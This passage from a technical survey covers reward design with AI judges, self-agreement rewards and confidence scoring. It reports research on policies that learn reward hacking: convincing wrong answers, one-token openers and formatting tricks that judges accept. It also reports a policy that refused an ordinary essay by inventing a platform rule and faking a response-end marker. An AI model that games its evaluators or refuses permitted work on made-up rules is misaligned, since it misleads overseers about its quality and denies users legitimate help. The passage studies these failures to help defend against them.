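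More varied scores aren't necessarily more accurate. RACE rewards a new rubric for widening the gap between two answers' scores while keeping the old rubric's ranking. If the old scores were 0.81 and 0.80, and the second answer was better, a new rubric that gives them 0.90 and 0.60 still earns the full reward. However, RACE's rubrics scored somewhat better on RewardBench 2, a test of whether judges recognise better answers, at 49.2 against 46.0 for the fixed-schedule method.

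Rubrics can also drift when a model revises them without labels. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* on reports about security problems in simulated cloud systems. They planted errors in some reports, and each report had to pass every check on a list.

Claude Opus 5.5 revised a hand-written rubric over four rounds. The original rubric had passed 97% of correct reports, but the revised one passed only 6% in one run and 11% in another. The model had added requirements the task never included, such as advice on fixing the problems. A second rubric, which the researchers had improved using 36 labelled reports, became too lenient. The model deleted a check for missing risks as too vague, and the share of unexpected omissions the rubric caught fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in the other.

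Across 12 series of revisions, the models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught a flawed report that every other check missed, and only 2 had helped fail a correct one.

Having the model test its own rubric didn't reveal the problem. In a separate experiment, the model wrote 72 test reports, and the judge's verdicts matched the ones it intended on at least 71 of them. Yet the rubric passed only 5.6% of the correct reports in the real set. Revising it once using the 36 labelled reports raised the pass rate to 81–83%. Changing the judge model usually made a difference of only a few points.

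Limiting the model to deleting or merging checks did no harm on the security reports, but on a set of summaries it cut the share of correct summaries that passed by 8 points. It was more reliable to protect checks that came from people or labels and to test any other changes against labelled examples. This kept 9 of 10 drifting rubrics within 5 points of their starting quality.

### Which judge to use

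A frozen judge is a sensible default while it can still tell the policy's answers apart and rejects most of the wrong ones. When its scores bunch together, the designer should check whether the answers have become equally good or the judge can no longer tell them apart. In the second case, the designer should improve the rubric or replace the judge.

An updated copy is defensible as a judge when it learns from something other than its own verdicts, such as human labels, checkable tasks or pairs of answers whose ranking an outside check has confirmed. Before each update takes effect, the old and new versions should score the same labelled answers, and the new one should be at least as accurate.

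Using the policy itself as judge is defensible when ground truth provides most of the reward, or when labelled samples taken during the run show that it still catches its own mistakes. Training a judge only on its own verdicts is hard to justify beyond a short experiment.

The *false-positive rate*, the share of the policy's wrong answers that the judge accepts, is the figure to measure for all three choices. With 100 wrong answers and a rate near 30%, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. If half the policy's answers are wrong, finding 100 wrong ones takes about 200 labels, which would cost $200 to $2,000 at $1 to $10 each. That is roughly what GPT-5.4 cost as the judge in DRACO, although expert labels for long agent tasks would cost more.

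## Stopping wrong answers that merely convince the judge

A judge's false-positive rate depends on which wrong answers it is given. Training against the judge favours the wrong answers it accepts, so a judge that catches most mistakes at the start of a run may miss most by the end.

Judges that grade without a reference answer are especially vulnerable to convincing wrong answers. Suppose a policy outputs 4:15 as a train's arrival time. The judge must either work out the arrival time itself or go by plausibility, such as whether the steps are clear and the time is reasonable. Most plausible answers are right, so the second method works fairly well until training starts to produce plausible answers that are wrong.

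*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured how much a judge gains from seeing the correct answer. The judge's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on right and wrong answers so that guessing scores 0.5, rose from 0.645 without a reference answer to 0.919 with one. On summaries, where many outputs are acceptable, a single reference was no better than none. *No Free Labels* (2025) found that judges without a reference agreed closely with human experts only on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves.

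An early sign of the problem came from an experiment with no training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 revised college application essays over five rounds, using scores and advice from a second instance of itself. The judge's scores rose well above those of human raters, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. A judge that saw each essay without the earlier rounds gave scores close to the human ones. The effect was weaker with GPT-4.

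### How training made mistakes more convincing

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied the same problem under training, using the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The model had to answer in a short format that left little room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20% and produced many wrong answers that it could learn to make convincing. It then went through two rounds of self-play, each much like a round of the self-rewarding loop. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and scored them from 0 to 1 without a reference answer. DPO trained it to prefer accepted answers, which scored at least 0.5, over rejected answers to the same question.

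Zhou then compared the model's final answers to 1,319 test questions with an answer key withheld from both the policy and the judge. Averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202.

The judge shared the policy's weights, so it might simply have become more lenient. To test this, Zhou had the original, frozen judge score the answers to 128 test questions. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers produced before self-play and 89% of those produced after, so the answers had become more convincing. The accepted wrong answers were also shorter on average, which rules out the usual bias towards length as the explanation.

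In another control, Zhou kept the algorithm and data but rewarded answers that exactly matched the answer key. The judge's pass rate then tracked accuracy, which rose by about 3 points. The inflation therefore came from using the judge as the reward.

When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, scores inflated in three of five runs, so a single run without inflation is weak evidence that a set-up is safe.

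### How large the gap can get

The *judge–truth gap* is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. The judge accepts some correct answers and some wrong ones, so

pass rate = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

where the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers the judge rejects. Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

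gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

Suppose a policy gets 20 of 100 answers right, and the judge accepts 19 of those and 74 of the 80 wrong ones. The judge's false-positive rate is 0.925 and its false-negative rate is 0.05. The gap between the pass rate and the accuracy is 0.93 − 0.20 = 0.73, which equals 0.8 × 0.925 − 0.2 × 0.05.

A false-positive rate can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy. This ceiling is arithmetic and holds for any judge. The experiments show how close training gets to it:

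| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, little reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, little reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, full reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

If a policy is usually right, its score can't be inflated much. The danger is greatest on tasks the policy can barely do, which are often the ones a developer most wants to train on. A ceiling on that inflation calculated before training holds only if accuracy doesn't fall during the run.

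### Stronger judges and panels

The obvious remedy is a better judge, or several. Zhou tested a number of them on the policy's wrong answers:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The policy itself | 65% | 91% |
| The policy, told to solve the problem before scoring | – | 72% |
| Larger model from the same family (Qwen3-14B) | 57% | 77% |
| Another family (Llama-3.1-8B) | 48% | 57% |
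| Another family (Gemma-3-12B) | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of three families, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |
| The same panel, used as the reward | 41% | 73% |

In every row but the last, the policy trained against its own verdicts and the other judges only rescored its answers. Judges from other families also accepted more of the mistakes, so self-preference can't explain the result.

The panel's 55% comes from the most favourable of three runs, and the average across all three was 65%. The panel also rejected more than a third of the correct answers, so it accepted correct answers only about 9 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Llama had the same problem.

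Using these judges as the reward didn't help much. A policy trained against Llama ended with a gap of 0.40. Training against the panel didn't change accuracy, but it taught the policy to satisfy all three judges at once. Qwen3-14B, a judge outside the panel, also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers, 56% before training and 85% after.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models and found that a judge from another model family filters answers better than the model that wrote them. That finding and the results above can both hold, because no policy in that study had been trained against a judge. A judge from another family can help with ordinary answers and still fail once training has selected for convincing mistakes.

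### Why panels share a weakness

Zhou also gives a mathematical argument against panels. It assumes that each wrong answer has some level of plausibility, and that every judge becomes more likely to accept an answer as that level rises. The argument covers any *monotone* rule for combining votes, such as majority voting or unanimity. Under a monotone rule, changing one vote from "reject" to "accept" can never change the panel's decision from accept to reject.

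Suppose half the wrong answers are clumsy and half are polished. Each of three judges accepts 20% of the clumsy ones and 80% of the polished ones, or 50% overall. If their verdicts were fully independent, all three would accept a wrong answer 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. If their verdicts are independent only within each kind of answer, the rate is the average of 0.2³ and 0.8³, or 26%. If training makes every wrong answer polished, it rises to 51%. As each judge's acceptance rate approaches 100%, so does the panel's, under any monotone voting rule.

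The argument assumes that all the judges respond to one shared signal, and the evidence for that is mixed. In Zhou's experiment, the three judges unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have accepted about 497, or 47% of the wrong answers. The verdicts were therefore somewhat dependent, but most of the panel's failure came from each judge being easy to fool.

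Other studies found stronger dependence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation)

With an error correlation of 0.39, nine judges are worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Better methods of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

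The shared signal looks less universal in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). Errors by GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 correlated at 0.56, but errors by frontier judges and small open models correlated at only 0.07. A mixed panel therefore carries more independent evidence, but its accuracy on the same test was 91.5%, against 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone.

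Neither study trained a policy against its judges. Such a policy could still find mistakes that every judge accepts, even if the correlation between judges is low on ordinary mistakes. An extra judge is most useful if it rejects convincing mistakes for a different reason than the other judges, such as having calculated the answer itself.

### Making the judge answer first

In *commit-first judging*, the judge must write its own answer before using the candidate answer, and it accepts the candidate only if the two match. The earlier prompt told the judge to solve the problem first but didn't enforce this, so the judge could read the candidate answer and reason its way to the same number instead of checking it independently.

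The false-positive rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012 when the judge had to write "My answer:" and a number before comparing answers, even though it could still see the candidate. A stricter version, blind solving, withholds the candidate until the judge has answered. With blind solving, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones on the full test set.

The method has a simple bound. If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the candidate, the judge can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake itself. So

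false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's accuracy on the questions the policy got wrong

Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, so the ceiling was about 7%. The measured rate was lower because two wrong numbers seldom match. On yes/no questions, any two wrong answers are the same, so that extra protection disappears.

The bound can also reveal when a judge only appears to work independently. When told to solve the problem first, the judge had a false-positive rate of 72%, ten times the bound, so the candidate answer must have influenced its solution. A designer can run the same test with a few hundred labelled answers. It is safer to withhold the candidate answer and have a program compare it with the judge's, because the judge then never sees the policy's wording.

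Zhou also used blind solving as the reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, which puts its true rate of accepting wrong answers below about 1%. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the reward prevented inflation without making the policy better at maths.

### When the judge commits to a wrong answer

Zhou's main experiment gave the judge an unusual advantage. The policy, with its reasoning suppressed, got about 20% of the problems right, while the same model solved 93% of them as a judge. In ordinary self-training, both roles would use full reasoning and might fail on the same questions. If the judge failed every question the policy failed, its accuracy on the policy's mistakes would be zero, the bound would allow a false-positive rate of 100%, and the reward would amount to the model agreeing with itself.

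Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the method with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to small Python tasks in twelve rounds of eight, and the two best solutions from each round seeded the next. Half of each score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. Gozel counted a solution as gamed if it scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests. Two of the four tasks were too easy to show any gaming. The other two gave opposite results, with two runs each:

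| Task | Gamed solutions out of 96, ordinary judging | Commit-first judging | Judge's own solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 | Correct |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 | Wrong |

On the first task, the winning program wrongly merged intervals that didn't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge quoted the faulty line and praised it. On the second task, the judge's own program accepted badly formed input, and commit-first judging rewarded solutions that did the same. In one run, the solutions ended with the same score as the judge on the hidden tests, 0.667.

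Gozel suggests having the judge solve the tasks several times beforehand and checking the results against hidden tests. This check cost pennies here. Opus 4.8 solved the interval task once in three attempts, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it every time. Under ordinary judging, Haiku let through only 4 gamed solutions out of 96. The more capable model was therefore the worse judge for this task. But three attempts are too few for a reliable estimate, and a judge that relies on one solution for a whole run may happen to write a good or a bad one.

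Open-ended answers are harder to match. In Zhou's coding test, a judge picked the best of 16 programs for each problem. The gap was the share of these picks that the judge passed minus the share that passed hidden tests. Having the judge commit to a sketch of a solution first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. A 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than the 8-billion one.

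For a news summary, a judge could list the main event, the people and the key numbers before it sees the candidate summary. Checking the summary against this list would catch a wrong number but not bad writing. Zhou leaves such extensions to future work.

Few developers seem to get commit-first judging by default. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, examined 24 ready-made judge configurations from eight popular software frameworks, and none used it. Nine included an instruction to work through the problem with the candidate answer already in view, the same instruction that had left Zhou's false-positive rate at 72%.

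### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that reasons at length is harder to fool when there is no reference answer to match. They used general instructions, such as writing essays. They treated a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, then used the smaller judges' scores to train policies.

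Judges that scored without reasoning failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The policies' scores from their own judges climbed towards the maximum of 9, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. With reasoning judges, both scores kept rising, so the training appeared to work.

One policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, refused to write an essay on good habits and claimed that platform rules forbade it. It then wrote a marker suggesting that its response had ended, added a note praising the refusal, and invented a rule to justify it. All 100 answers the researchers inspected used this strategy. The strategy still fooled gpt-oss-120b after they rewrote the judging prompt to target it. GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment, chose this policy's creative writing over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

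The "gold standard" was another model, gpt-oss-120b, not ground truth. The reasoning judges had also been trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and may have picked up its blind spots along with its skill. Reasoning judges trained without that reasoning failed in the usual way, and the gold-standard score fell.

### Surface tricks that work even with a reference

Giving the judge the correct answer helps only if the judge uses it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges become unreliable when the reference conflicts with their own knowledge. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed that a policy in training had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution". Its judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted these even though its prompt included the correct answers.

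On GSM8K, that judge accepted the bare phrase "Thought process:" 91% of the time. GPT-4o accepted a blank space 36% of the time on the same problems, and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted one 58% of the time on harder maths. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current judges, but the tests are easy to repeat.

Asking the judge to reason and taking a majority of five votes gave mixed results, and for a smaller Qwen model it raised the average acceptance of such tricks on GSM8K from 13% to 88%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt, so that it had only two answers to compare, worked much better on maths. It cut the 72-billion-parameter judge's acceptance rate on GSM8K from 88% to zero. Zhao and colleagues also retrained judges on 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong, which brought the rate close to zero without hurting ordinary judging.

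Formatting can have a similar effect. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a Qwen3-4B model trained on factual questions with GPT-4o as judge. After about 400 training steps, its judged accuracy on a separate set of questions jumped from about 5% to 95%. The model had started adding headings, bullet points and made-up "Key context" sections. At the end of training, GPT-4o graded the model's answers to a fixed sample of 150 questions, with the correct answers provided. It accepted 31.3% of the model's answers, but only 6.7% contained the correct answer.

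Repeating the judgment didn't help, because GPT-4o gave at least 95% of the answers the same grade in all five tries. Su also had GPT-4o reformat answers from the untrained model without changing their content, and their judged accuracy rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The problem occurred in only one of 16 training runs and didn't recur after Su switched to a much shorter judging prompt. With a single case, it's hard to know whether the new prompt prevented it.

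A designer can estimate which trick a policy will find first. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) multiplies how often the starting policy produces a trick by how often the judge accepts it. Suppose training uses 256 answers per step. A trick that appears in 2% of answers and succeeds 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that appears in 1% and succeeds 90% of the time earns about 2.3, so the policy should exploit the first trick sooner, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

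In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, this measure picked out the first trick exploited. The judge's acceptance rate alone did so in 6. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO reinforces a trick much more strongly if it works when honest attempts fail. If the judge accepts just one of eight answers, that answer gets a multiplier of about 2.5, whereas if it accepts six, each gets about 0.5.

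Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks in the policy's earlier training data because the untouched policy almost never produced them. The untouched policy didn't exploit any tricks within 300 steps, but it might in a longer run, since the formatting trick in Su's case took about 400 steps to appear.

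## Rewarding agreement among a model's own answers

Self-agreement rewards are based on comparing a policy's answers with each other, so there is no judge to persuade. The policy can still raise its score by becoming more consistent without becoming more accurate. This problem differs from rewarding separate graders for agreeing, because all the answers come from one model.

### How majority-vote rewards work

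Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the same questions it has to answer, without seeing the solutions. Each round has four steps:

1. The policy writes 64 solutions to a question.
2. A script extracts the final answers and finds the most common one.
3. A solution earns 1 if its final answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise.
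4. GRPO updates the policy on 32 of the solutions, and the new policy votes in the next round.

The majority vote can be right even when most of the policy's answers are wrong. If a policy solves a problem 30% of the time and its wrong answers are all different, the right answer wins the vote, and training makes it more common. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

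Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways a vote can go wrong. The sample may by chance favor an answer other than the policy's most common one, or the most common answer may be wrong. Larger samples fix only the first problem. On a yes/no question, a vote of 65 answers is right about 95% of the time if the policy is right 60% of the time, but wrong about 95% of the time if the policy is right 40% of the time. Both cases produce a clear majority, so telling them apart requires outside labels.

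Zuo and colleagues argue that a wrong vote does limited harm. Early in their AIME run, the vote was right on only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct, because most wrong answers didn't match the winning answer and so earned 0. But reward accuracy can be high even when every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. Suppose 17 of 100 solutions share one wrong answer, 5 are right, and 78 are scattered among other wrong answers. The 78 zeros are correct, so reward accuracy is 78%, but the 17 solutions that share a mistake get all the positive rewards and the 5 right ones get 0.

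### Rewarding confidence directly

Related methods skip the vote and reward the policy for high confidence in each word. *Entropy* measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible next words, and *self-certainty* measures how far that spread is from even. An even spread over four words has an entropy of 1.39 and a self-certainty of 0. Giving one word 97% and the others 1% each lowers the entropy to 0.17 and raises the self-certainty to 2.08, whether or not the favoured word is right.

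Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained several small models on such rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes below its starting level. Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, and only a little from better reasoning. The models also used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change in reasoning. Models already tuned to follow instructions gained little.

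The reward formula affects how training fails. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards. Rewarding the product of all the words' probabilities led to very short answers, since each extra word lowers the product. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with self-certainty and majority voting.

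Majority voting also collapsed less often than an entropy reward when Wang and colleagues tested five models on six sets of questions. It collapsed before the end of training in 3 of the 30 combinations, compared with 11 for the entropy reward.

### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose a policy gives one wrong answer to a question 40% of the time and the right answer 35% of the time, and scatters the remaining 25% over other answers. He and colleagues derive how far a majority-vote reward can move the policy in one round. If the leading answer has probability *p*, its new probability is at most

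*p* × *k* ÷ (*p* × *k* + 1 − *p*)

where *k* is larger when the penalty for changing the policy is weaker. With *k* = 2 and the wrong answer winning every vote, the policy changes as follows:

| Round | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Chance that 32 samples include the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 40% | 35% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% | 95% |
| 6 | 98% | 1.3% | 35% |
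| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 3% |

The average reward equals the leading answer's share, so it climbs from 0.40 to 0.999 while accuracy falls from 35% to 0.1%. Once all the samples agree, GRPO's multipliers are zero and the policy learns nothing more from that question. Real updates move the policy only part of the way each round, so it takes longer to reach full agreement.

If the right answer had started with 40%, the same arithmetic would have raised accuracy to 99.9%. Like training a judge on its own majority votes, this process strengthens whichever answer leads, which explains both the early gains and the risk of reinforcing a wrong answer.

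The table also doesn't account for chance. With 32 samples, the right answer would win the first vote more than a third of the time, and a few such wins could make it the model's most common answer. Voting over more samples makes that less likely, so on this question it would reinforce the wrong answer more reliably.

He et al. saw a similar pattern when they trained a small model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, on only 3 problems.

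### From wrong answers to one answer for everything

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran majority-vote training for longer in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of maths problems and tested it on other competition problems. On two of the sets, its best accuracy matched that of a model trained on the true answers. The third set, DAPO, was the hardest and had about 17,000 problems. Accuracy there kept pace at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply as the reward jumped.

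By then the model was writing near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This failure is broader than settling on the wrong answer to particular questions, but a policy that always answers "0" still wins every vote among its own answers.

The number of problems also affects whether training collapses. In experiments by He and colleagues, majority-vote training stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation, using a model in which each problem has its own parameter and one shared parameter shifts the answers to all of them. Adding problems slows learning on each one, but the shared parameter still learns from all of them. A small shared bias therefore has more time to grow before the individual answers settle. Halving the shared parameter's influence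 roughly quadruples the number of problems needed for collapse.

When Ding removed the shared direction from a small neural network, the collapse disappeared. But the theory was poor at predicting which of the network's runs would collapse, so a designer can't use it to calculate a safe number of problems. A small set isn't always safe either. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, majority voting collapsed on AIME 2025, another short competition set, for two models that started with less than 1% accuracy.

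### Stopping early and choosing easier problems

Shafayat and colleagues tested three partial remedies. The first was to hold out 1% of the DAPO problems with their true answers and stop training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so this small labelled sample was enough to decide when to stop.

The second was to have the original model vote once, before training, and keep those labels for the whole run. This was more stable than voting again each round and about as accurate. Because the labels are fixed, the policy can no longer earn a high reward by giving the same answer to everything, but any wrong labels also go uncorrected.

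The third was a curriculum limited to the easiest third of the problems. Choosing them by how many of the model's initial answers agreed, which needs no labels, worked about as well as choosing them by true accuracy. Training stayed stable for three passes through the data and worked nearly as well as training on the full set with true answers. The method assumes that larger majorities are right more often, and it keeps any question on which the model is confidently wrong.

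### Changing where the vote comes from

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tried two ways to make an empty consensus harder to reach. In one, another model rephrases each question, and the majority answer to each version becomes the label for the other.

In the second, a slowly changing teacher supplies the votes. After each step, the teacher's parameters become a weighted average of their old values and the policy's. The weight on the old values rises from 0.99 at the start to 0.9999 by the end, so changes in the policy affect the teacher more and more slowly.

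Plain majority voting collapsed on both main training sets, MATH and DAPO. The rephrasing method was stable on MATH but still collapsed on DAPO, while the slow teacher was stable on both. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Base trained on DAPO:

| Training signal | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 71.2% | 26.2% | 21.1% |
| True answers | 83.6% | 85.1% | 52.9% |
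| Plain majority vote | 73.4% | 64.1% | 40.8% |
| Rephrased questions | 73.8% | 75.9% | 43.8% |
| Slow teacher | 77.8% | 91.9% | 48.5% |

In one example, the model trained by plain majority vote correctly simplified a fraction and worked out that the answer was 142, then gave its final answer as 0. Models trained with either new method answered 142.

The evidence for the slow teacher is stronger than the evidence for rephrasing. The slow teacher's labels became more accurate during training, while a frozen teacher's labels barely improved. Much of the benefit from rephrasing may come from having more questions. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on MATH scored 93.7% on GSM8K with crossed labels and 93.5% when it trained on both versions of each question with ordinary votes. The DAPO runs may also have been too short to show a collapse. They lasted only about 300 steps, and He and colleagues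 saw even their most stable majority-vote settings collapse at around 1,000.

Neither method would reliably correct the policy in the 40/35 example. The teacher's most common answer is initially the same wrong one, and rephrasing helps only if the new wording makes the right answer the most common.

### How much exploration prevents collapse

Another approach adds *exploration*, meaning any training term that keeps the policy's answers varied. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) worked out how much exploration is needed to prevent collapse in a simplified model of one question. The policy earns a reward when its answer matches another sample, and a term of strength *c* pulls it towards giving all *n* possible answers equally often.

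When *c* is below 1/*n*, the policy almost always settles on its initial leading answer. When *c* is above *n*/(4(*n* − 1)), it ends up giving every answer equally often. Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting point. With ten answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.278.

Preventing collapse requires the least strength early on. If one of ten answers leads with probability *M* below one half and the rest are equally likely, the strength must exceed (10/9) × *M* × (1 − *M*), which is about 0.18 when the leader has 20% and 0.27 when it has 40%. These values don't apply to other rewards; for a majority vote among 16 samples, the corresponding thresholds are 0.363 and 0.766.

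A more practical form of exploration is a bonus for rare answers. An answer given by a share *s* of the group earns an extra *c* × log(1/*s*), using the natural logarithm. Near collapse, a group of *G* samples typically has *G* − 1 copies of the leading answer and one other. The leader earns 1 for winning the vote, plus a tiny bonus of *c* × log(*G*/(*G* − 1)). The other answer earns *c* × log *G*. The difference between the two bonuses is *c* × log(*G* − 1), so the rare answer earns more when

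*c* > 1/log(*G* − 1)

For groups of 8, the threshold is 0.514 if the bonus goes into the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Adding it afterwards requires a coefficient about two to three times as large.

Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 maths problems, chosen so that the model's majority answer was initially wrong on half of them. They used groups of 8 and a coefficient of 0.6. After 200 steps without the bonus, the model had collapsed onto one answer on 66–79% of the problems where its initial answers weren't nearly unanimous, compared with at most 2% with the bonus.

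| | Right on a single try | At least one right answer in 32 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 35.4% | – |
| Majority vote | 48.1% | 56.1% |
| Majority vote with bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% |

The bonus kept more right answers among the samples but lost nearly all of the gain in single-try accuracy. According to their theory, exploration that treats all answers alike preserves their order, so in the 40/35 example the right answer stays available but never overtakes the wrong one. Correcting the majority requires information that favours the right answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets this information by checking answers with an external tool.

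Keeping right answers available is useful if a separate selector can identify them. When a separate model chose the best of 32 solutions, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it. But the untrained model reached 60.3%, so a designer with a good selector might do better to skip this training.

### When agreement is usable

Majority-vote rewards work well when the task has short final answers that a program can compare and the starting model's most common answer is usually right. The designer should check the second condition on the actual training questions, because a model can be reliable on school maths and consistently wrong on harder problems.

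A reasonable test is to sample 32 answers to each of about 200 questions with known answers, and record how often the most common answer is right, grouped by its share of the samples. Suppose the most common answer is right on 90% of questions where it has at least 60% of the samples, but on only 45% of the rest. The designer could then train on the first group and leave out the second. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) also rewards only strong consensus. If large majorities are often wrong too, filtering by share won't help, and the task needs an outside check.

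He et al. propose a different test, in which they run majority-vote training and count the steps until fewer than 1% of rewards are correct. Across seven models, those that took more steps to reach that point also gained more from training on true answers. He et al. call the test label-free, but their definition requires the true answers to count correct rewards.

An early rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the votes are right. He and colleagues also trained a model on 32 problems where nearly all the initial majorities were wrong, and it still improved on other maths tests. The designer therefore needs to check the votes directly and hold out some labelled questions to decide when to stop training.

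## Scoring stated confidence with proper scoring rules

Questions with known answers can also train a policy to grade itself accurately. The policy states the probability that its answer is right and, once the answer is checked, gets a higher reward the closer that probability was to the outcome. Ignoring the self-grade would leave it uncorrected, and using it as the reward would inflate it. The formula matters because some natural choices reward exaggeration.

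### What makes a scoring rule proper

A *scoring rule* turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. It is *proper* if stating the true probability gives the best possible average score, and *strictly proper* if stating any other probability gives a worse average.

The Brier rule charges a penalty equal to the squared error. If the policy states confidence *c*, a right answer costs (1 − *c*)² and a wrong answer costs *c*². For an answer that is right with probability *p*, the average penalty is

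*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The stated confidence affects only the first term, which is zero when *c* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper. If an answer is right 60% of the time, the average loss is 0.24 for a stated confidence of 0.6, 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.40 for 1.0.

Absolute error, which DeepSeekMath-V2 uses in one of its rewards, is not a proper scoring rule. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, stating a confidence of 0.6 gives an expected error of 0.48, while stating 1.0 gives 0.40, so the model scores better by overstating its confidence.

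The log rule gives log(*c*) for a right answer and log(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, using natural logarithms. The average score is *p* log(*c*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *c*). Its slope with respect to *c* is *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *c*), which is zero only when *c* equals *p*. For the 60% answer, stating 0.6 scores −0.67 on average and stating 0.99 scores −1.85. A wrong answer given with confidence 1 scores minus infinity, so practical versions keep confidences slightly above 0 and below 1.

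A policy is *calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence, usually into ten bins, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by bin size. A policy that always states 0.9 and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.30. If it always stated 0.6, its ECE would be 0, but its confidence would not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

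### Why calibration alone rewards failure

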